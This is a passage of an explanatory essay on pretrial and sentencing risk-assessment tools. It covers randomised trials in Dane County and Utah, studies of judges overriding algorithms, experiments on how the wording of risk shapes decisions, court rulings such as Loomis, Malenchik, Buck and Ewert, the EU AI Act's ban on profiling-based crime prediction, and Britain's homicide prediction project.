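Studies like these compare periods or groups that may differ in other ways. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment from 2017 to 2019. Court commissioners, who decide on bail there, saw the scores and a recommendation in half the hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that staff calculated scores for every case, and the case number, which prosecutors couldn't manipulate, determined whether the commissioner saw them.

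*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. Showing the commissioner the report changed some decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for a new arrest, 45% were released without cash bail when the commissioner saw the report, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. But new arrests, violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly.

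The same team ran the Utah trial described earlier, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Combining the counts that Imai and colleagues give for Utah with the Dane County results produces these figures (the Dane County bail figures come from interim data):

| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score shown | Utah, no score | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
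| New arrest or citation | 27% | 28% | 16% | 17% |

In Utah, seeing the score made judges more lenient, and the small difference in arrests could easily be due to chance. Anyone who thinks cash bail does a lot of harm would count that as a success. Imai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by trying different weights for the harms of bail and crime. The more harmful they assume bail to be, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

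In Dane County, commissioners' decisions changed in both directions, and the changes roughly cancelled out in the average. When the tool recommended cash bail, commissioners who saw its report set cash bail in 52% of cases, compared with 43% for those who didn't. When it recommended release without cash, those who saw the report agreed 89% of the time, compared with 85% for those who didn't.

Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses about why outcomes didn't change. The tool may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates were surprisingly similar across scores. Bail decisions may also have had little effect on what defendants did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision, while the other 95% would either stay out of trouble or get into it regardless.

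The trial may not show how scores affect every court. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a 2025 paper, used simulations based on the Dane County data to study how the way cases are assigned to judges can change the measured effect. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases may react to them differently from one who sees them in every case.

### Reforms that included a score

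Evaluations that compare a place before and after it adopted the Public Safety Assessment show better results. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* lists several in which courts released more people before trial and arrests didn't rise. In one comparison of 250 cases before the changes with 250 after, the release rate rose from 53% to 73%, with no significant difference in safety or court attendance.

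But these places usually changed other things at the same time. New Jersey nearly eliminated money bail, and its police began issuing more summonses instead of making arrests. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the biggest change in release conditions came at a first hearing held before anyone had calculated the score, so the magistrates could not have been using it. The researchers suggest that adopting the tool changed the local culture, which is possible. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports that using less jail can improve public safety in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, but the reforms there also included programmes that sent people to treatment instead of jail.

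These evaluations can still help a county decide whether to adopt a whole package of reforms. They are good evidence that many places can release more people safely, but they do little to show that judges need a risk score to do it.

### When judges overrule the score

The tools might do more to improve outcomes if judges followed them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrule the tool's recommendations. Judges might overrule the tool because they want to release more people, or because they disagree with it about who is dangerous. To separate these reasons, the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

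Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested. If releasing the 70 defendants with the lowest scores would have resulted in only 10 such failures, the judge's overrides led to two extra. The judge jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

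The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, in similar cases, but differed in how they used information it didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they detained more low-risk people after another defendant the court had released was arrested for a serious violent crime.

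This seems to contradict *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which found in interim data from Dane County that following the tool's recommendations automatically would have led to more mistakes than the commissioners made. But the comparison didn't hold the release rate constant. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners working without it set bail in 25%. Only 5% of the defendants had a new violent arrest, so almost any system that sets bail more often will make more mistakes by this measure. Commissioners could make fewer mistakes than the tool just by being more lenient, even if they were worse at telling who was dangerous.

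Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model, to make bail decisions from the same facts about each defendant. It too set bail unnecessarily often. Today's models are far more capable, but the same few facts would limit them as well.

Judges also overrule the tool more often for some groups than for others. In a 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the new policy more.

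Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that judges differed widely in how often they accepted a recommendation to release. About 15% of judges accepted it less than 40% of the time, while 22% accepted it more than 70% of the time. The second group released more than three times as many defendants as the first, but the defendants they released reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller. However, the study measured agreement only when the tool recommended release, so a judge who released nearly everybody without looking at the scores would count as following the tool. The results therefore support releasing more people at least as much as they support trusting the tool.

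Banning overrides would improve most judges' predictions in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, but it would worsen those of the best 10%. It would also stop judges from showing mercy for reasons unrelated to risk. A court could instead tell judges how their past overrides turned out, which they rarely learn otherwise.

Professionals may make better use of a score when they are asked only to predict. In a 2025 study, Portela and colleagues asked people to predict whether prisoners released in Catalonia would return to prison, then showed them an algorithm's forecast and let them change their answers. The participants included professionals who use RisCanvi at work. The forecast made participants' answers more accurate, and the professionals and students of relevant subjects did better than people recruited online. The professionals didn't want a fully automatic system but valued a second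 opinion in hard cases. Nobody in the experiment had to worry about blame or what a prisoner deserved, which may be why the forecast helped more than scores seem to in court.

### Does "high risk" sound like a fact about the person?

Most judges evidently don't treat a tool's label as the truth about a defendant, since they often overrule it. In Utah, judges set cash bail in about 72% of the cases where the tool recommended release without it. *Ghosting the Machine*, a 2023 study of a risk tool in Pennsylvania, found that most of the judges interviewed ignored the tool.

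Judges may misunderstand what a risk score means. "High risk" can mean a 12% chance of violence in one setting and 45% in another. A judge who hears only the label has to guess the probability, and may think violence is much closer to probable than it is.

Even when risk is given as a number, its wording can affect decisions. In an experiment that Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published in 2000, psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient. When they read how many of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read the same risk as a percentage, 21% refused. Slovic's explanation is that people picture 20 violent patients when they read "20 out of 100", but not when they read "20%".

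In a 2011 study by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John, people playing judges generally chose to confine a man when told he had a 26% chance of being violent, but others generally chose to release him when told he had a 74% chance of not being violent. Both statements describe the same risk, so at least one group wasn't responding only to its size.

The same risk score can also affect richer and poorer defendants differently. In an experiment with 340 judges, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues (2020) found that risk information made judges less likely to imprison a relatively wealthy defendant, but more likely to imprison a poor one with the same crime and risk level. Perhaps the judges saw the wealthier man's risk as something he could overcome and the poor man's as part of who he was.

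Changes in wording don't always have an effect. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* found no support for the idea that presenting results differently gives them more influence over release recommendations. Participants in most of the other experiments read about imaginary defendants, while people who see scores every week may learn to ignore either the format or the score itself.

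These experiments suggest that people treat a score more as a reason for or against a decision than as a fact, and that they weigh it differently depending on the wording and the defendant. This is still a problem, because judges who believed every label would at least make consistent mistakes across defendants.

### A notice for risk reports

Pollanen proposes printing a notice on any report that labels a defendant high-risk for violence. The notice would tell the judge that the flag doesn't mean the defendant will be violent, that it is correct about one time in nine (11%), well below "more likely than not", and that a court would have to detain nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence. The warnings that Wisconsin's courts require don't include figures like these.

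The one-in-nine figure is a general estimate, based on a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, but results from real courts can come close. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that in Harris County, Texas, 10.2% of defendants with the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag were arrested for violence, compared with 3.6% of those without it. A local notice should use local figures like these, including the rate for people without the flag, so the judge can tell whether 10% is unusually high.

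Pollanen didn't test the notice on judges, and the wording experiments make its effect hard to predict. "One in nine" might make a judge picture the one violent person, while "does not mean the defendant will be violent" draws attention to the other eight. The comparison with "more likely than not" could also mislead, since that isn't the legal test for detention. Still, the notice would make it harder for a judge to assume that the label means "probably violent". A court could test the notice cheaply by printing it on a random half of its reports.

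### From accuracy to outcomes

In the New York simulation, a program made every decision, but in court a score can affect what a defendant does only by first changing the judge's decision. In the interim Dane County data, showing judges the report raised their agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points, or about 56 decisions in every 1,000. If 5% of those defendants behaved differently because of the bail decision, the score would change the behaviour of about three defendants in every 1,000. A trial would need several hundred thousand defendants to detect an effect that small.

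A more accurate tool would hardly change this calculation unless judges followed it more often or had a better option than bail. Detention reduces arrests before trial more than bail does, but for borderline defendants it also leads to more arrests later. In a court like Dane County's, an effective way to get people to their hearings or keep them out of trouble would probably do more good than a more accurate prediction.

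## What do courts and legislatures allow?

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American decision on risk scores at sentencing. Loomis argued that his COMPAS risk score had unlawfully helped send him to prison. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges continue to consider COMPAS scores, as long as they received written warnings about the tool.

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea deal, the other three charges were dismissed but "read in", so the judge could still consider them. The judge found the prosecutors' account more convincing.

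The sentencing report included COMPAS bar charts showing Loomis as high-risk for pretrial misconduct, recidivism and violence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools, which suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis got six years in prison followed by five under supervision, out of a possible total of 17 and a half.

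### Loomis's three arguments

Loomis claimed that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedures. He first argued that a court must sentence people on accurate information, and that he couldn't check a score whose formula Northpointe kept secret. The court replied that he could check what went into it. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

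That would let him correct a wrong answer, but not question how much the answer counted. A lawyer can look up that a pending charge adds three points on the Public Safety Assessment and argue that a weak charge shouldn't count so heavily. Loomis's lawyer had no such figure to dispute. A psychologist who testified for Loomis pointed out that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

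His second argument was that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not "a particular high-risk individual", and said there would be a constitutional problem if the score decided the sentence. But it thought the score, as one more piece of information, would help a judge tailor the sentence. That is reasonable if the score adds something new, but according to Northpointe's own guide, the scores rest largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered. A judge who gives separate weight to the record and the score may be counting the same convictions twice.

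Loomis's third argument was that COMPAS took sex into account, though nobody in court could establish how. The state said that the tool scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex, while Loomis suspected that it treated being male as a cause of crime. The court decided that it didn't matter which was right, because a tool that left out sex would produce inaccurate scores for both men and women. Loomis hadn't claimed a violation of equal protection, so the court didn't have to decide whether the reasoning in *Craig v. Boren*, the drinking-age case, prohibited using sex in this way.

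The higher court upheld the sentence. The trial judge had said after sentencing that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the higher court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight".

### The limits and the warnings

Under *Loomis*, a judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk people from prison, setting the conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence.

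Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and add five cautions:

- The company has kept secret how the tool weighs its facts.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares people with a national sample. Nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular checking.
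- COMPAS was meant for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. Judges may use the score to help decide whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community, but not whether to send him to prison. These are often the same decision, because a defendant who can't be supervised safely will usually go to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify this in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But a judge has no reason to consider a score that never influences him, and if it does influence him, he has relied on it at least a little.

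Loomis's case suggests that warnings don't change much. His report already stated that risk scores were "not intended to determine" how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the scores in sentencing, and the judge cited them when refusing probation.

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case argued that the required warnings don't indicate how serious the tools' problems are, that judges aren't equipped to work this out themselves, and that judges are under pressure to use the tools anyway. The warnings give no error rates, so a judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions can't tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it.

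Justice Abrahamson, who joined the main opinion, wanted trial judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would be harder to skip over than a printed notice. But she also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, which she called a mistake. A trial judge with a full calendar is unlikely to learn more about the tool than the state's highest court did.

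### Indiana's more welcoming rule

Six years earlier, the Indiana Supreme Court had been much more enthusiastic in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, a high-risk score, and a second questionnaire suggested he was probably dependent on drugs or alcohol. The trial judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, suspending two in favour of probation.

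The Indiana Supreme Court held that a score can't count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance and can't determine the length of a sentence. It quoted the LSI-R manual's statement that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". But the court encouraged judges to use scores when deciding how someone serves a sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what treatment to order.

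The same rule applies to low scores, which a trial court can't treat as a mitigating circumstance under *Malenchik*. The Indiana Office of Court Services' summary, *J.S. v. State* (2010), describes a companion case in which a man convicted of child molesting complained that the trial court hadn't treated his relatively low LSI-R score that way.

The length of a sentence is hard to separate in practice from the way someone serves it. Suppose two burglars each get six years, and the judge suspends two years for the one with a low risk score and none for the other. Both sentences are formally six years, but the second burglar faces two more years in prison because of his score.

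Malenchik also objected that the LSI-R counted things like family problems and money. The court saw nothing wrong with this, because state law already required sentencing reports to describe a person's family and economic status. But a judge might want to know that a man is poor to set a fine he can pay or to understand why he stole, so the requirement doesn't show that poverty should count as a reason to lock him up.

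The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. The same year, in *State v. Walls*, the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled that a judge had violated due process by refusing to let a defendant see his full LSI-R assessment. The ruling gave Kansas defendants roughly what Loomis already had, a chance to check the answers in his assessment. In 2018 Iowa's highest court declined to decide a due process challenge to risk scores because the defendant hadn't raised it at sentencing.

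### Race in *Buck v. Davis*

American courts are stricter about race. Duane Buck killed his former girlfriend and another man in Texas in 1995. The jury had to decide whether he would be dangerous in the future, as Texas juries do in capital cases. His own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who thought Buck probably wouldn't be violent but also testified that being Black made him statistically more likely to be. The jury deliberated for two days and sentenced him to death.

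In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled for Buck by six votes to two. According to Howe's *Opinion analysis*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that no competent defence lawyer would introduce such evidence about a client. A lower court had thought two brief mentions of race were unlikely to have affected the jury, but Roberts answered that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses". Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the brutality of the murders and Buck's lack of remorse would have led the jury to the same sentence anyway. Buck later got a life sentence in a plea deal.

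The Court ruled on the lawyer's incompetence, not on what a forecast may contain. But it didn't ask whether Quijano's statistic was accurate, because accuracy couldn't have justified using it. In *Loomis*, the claim that including sex makes the forecast more accurate was enough for the court to allow it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court, citing racial bias, reopens the case of Texas death row* (2017) reports that Roberts said in the courtroom, "Our laws punish people for what they do, not for who they are." Taken literally, that would also rule out adding points to a risk score for youth, and perhaps for unemployment. The Court didn't go that far, and *Barefoot* still allows psychiatrists to tell a jury, on grounds other than race, that a defendant will be dangerous.

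### Canada's duty to check

One of the Wisconsin cautions was that nobody had validated COMPAS for the state's own population. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal prison service had broken the law by using risk assessment tools on Indigenous prisoners without taking reasonable steps to check that the tools were valid for them.

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools, including the VRAG, Static-99 and a checklist for psychopathy. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Prison officials had considered some of the results when deciding his security level, his requests for escorted leave and whether to recommend parole.

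Both sides of the dispute over margins of error for individuals testified at the trial, Stephen Hart for Ewert and Marnie Rice, one of the VRAG's developers, for the government. Rice said the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. Hart said cultural differences probably made them work differently to some degree, but he couldn't tell whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. The judge preferred Hart's evidence.

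An appeals court ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous people, though the research he needed to show this didn't exist. The Supreme Court of Canada looked instead at the law governing federal prisons, which requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and could have done the research, but it kept using the tools without checking them. Seven of the nine justices declared that it had broken the law.

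The other two judges thought that "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, so the prison service only had to record the test scores correctly. That would make the duty almost pointless for risk tools, because a correctly recorded score can still be a badly wrong prediction. The majority's reading also makes validating the tests the job of the prison service, which has the records of thousands of prisoners, rather than of a prisoner, who has no way to do it.

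The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because there was no evidence that the tools exaggerated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The declaration he won didn't overturn any decision about him. According to the court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), he would have to challenge each decision separately.

The court also did not say how accurate a tool has to be, and accuracy can be difficult to check for a small group. Suppose that, according to the manual, half of high-scoring prisoners reoffend, and researchers can find only 60 Indigenous prisoners with high scores, of whom 24 (40%) reoffended. The 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 53%, so the manual's figure could be right for Indigenous prisoners or about 20 percentage points too high. The service would have taken a reasonable step to check the tool but still would not know whether it was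 accurate for them.

*Ewert* rests on a law about federal prisons, so it doesn't directly govern how judges use scores in bail and sentencing decisions. The Law Commission of Ontario, which advises on law reform, examined those decisions in *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (2025). It published *AI in Criminal Justice*, the final report of the wider project, in October 2026. The commission's *Project Overview* calls the report the first comprehensive study of how Canada's criminal justice system uses and regulates AI, and says it makes 29 recommendations. These don't bind any court or prison unless governments adopt them.

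### The European ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, prohibits selling or using an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

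The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. It lists facts that can't support a prediction by themselves, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car. The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, give the example of police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status. Pasco County's practice of marking pupils as "at risk" over a bad grade or a few missed days could well fall under the ban if software of the kind the Act covers had picked the pupils.

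The Act still allows several kinds of prediction. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Under the guidelines, forecasts about places also usually fall outside the ban, as do searches for suspicious transactions by companies or for smuggled goods on known trafficking routes.

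It is unclear how the Act's ban on predictions based "solely" on profiling applies to a program that calculates a score from age and earlier convictions. The program only processes personal data, so on a strict reading the Act bans it. But a conviction is also an objective fact about a crime, although not about the crime the program predicts. The Act separately lists "high-risk" systems, which it regulates instead of banning. These include tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of offending or reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, and tools that assess past criminal behaviour. If the ban covered every tool based on criminal records, that part of the list would apply to very little. Tools like Catalonia's RisCanvi are therefore more likely to be regulated than banned.

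"High-risk" here describes the tool, not the person it scores. Developers must use suitable and representative data, document the tool's accuracy, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. Public bodies must assess how using it would affect fundamental rights. Together, these duties resemble the validation in *Ewert* and the warnings in *Loomis*.

They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for tools of this kind. The Act as passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance. The proposed delay doesn't affect the ban, which is in force as of December 2026.

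A simple points table might escape both the ban and the duties. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and it isn't clear whether this excludes a tool like the Public Safety Assessment. Researchers derived its points from data, but a clerk can add them up by hand. Excluding such tools would reward developers for making them simple enough to check, but a wrong label from a points table harms a defendant as much as one from a neural network.

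### Britain's homicide project

The AI Act doesn't govern British public bodies, and the British government has tried to predict homicide, one of the rarest crimes. In April 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents it had obtained about a Ministry of Justice project, which the ministry had originally called the "homicide prediction project" and then renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The project aimed to find out whether adding police data to the ministry's own records would better identify people likely to kill.

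The documents described police sharing records on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The records could include the age at which someone first had contact with the police or first appeared as a victim, including of domestic violence. They also covered mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which officials expected to be strong predictors. Statewatch said that some of the data came from people with no convictions, and that a model built on police records would repeat the police's bias against ethnic minorities and poor people.

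The ministry replied that the project was for research only. It said it was using data on convicted offenders to understand the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence, and that it would publish a report. If that is right, the project itself can't lead to anyone's imprisonment, although people might still object to the use of their health records.

The objections would become much stronger if probation officers began to act on the results. Suppose one in 1,000 people on probation will kill someone, and a new model's high-risk label has a likelihood ratio of 20, more than three times the top of Pollanen's range for published tools. About 2% of the people with the label would go on to kill. A probation officer could reasonably offer everyone with the label more help, but treating them as future murderers would be a serious mistake. If having been a victim of domestic violence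 raised the score, some victims might also have a new reason not to report it.

### Warn, validate or prohibit

The approaches in Wisconsin, Canada and Europe address different problems, so a tool can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about most of the people it labels. Take a violence label that is right 12% of the time:

| Approach | What it asks of a forecast | Would it allow the 12% label? |
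|---|---|---|
| Warn (*Loomis*) | The judge knows the tool's limits and has other reasons for the sentence | Yes, and the notice needn't mention the 12% |
| Validate (*Ewert*) | Officials take reasonable steps to check that the tool works for people like this one | Probably, if the 12% holds for them too |
| Prohibit (AI Act) | The forecast doesn't rest solely on a profile or personality | Yes, if it also rests on facts about criminal activity |

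A warning takes the least effort, but its effect depends on the judge, and the judge in *Loomis* had already been warned. Validation takes more work and is the only one of the three that can produce a useful number. But even a perfectly validated tool might add points for something that shouldn't count against anyone, such as a father's conviction. *Buck* addresses that problem for race, and the European ban addresses part of it for other characteristics. The ban only prohibits forecasts based entirely on such facts, however, so a tool could combine them with a criminal record and still be legal.

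These rules, *Salerno*, and the "clear and convincing" standard all leave open how likely a crime must be before the state can lock someone up to prevent it. A legislature could set a minimum, for example by barring detention for danger unless the chance of serious violence within six months is at least 30%. Lawmakers would then have to defend the figure in public, including to the families of people killed by someone whose estimated risk was below it. They avoid that argument by not setting a figure, but then every judge who reads a risk score has to choose one, usually without stating it.
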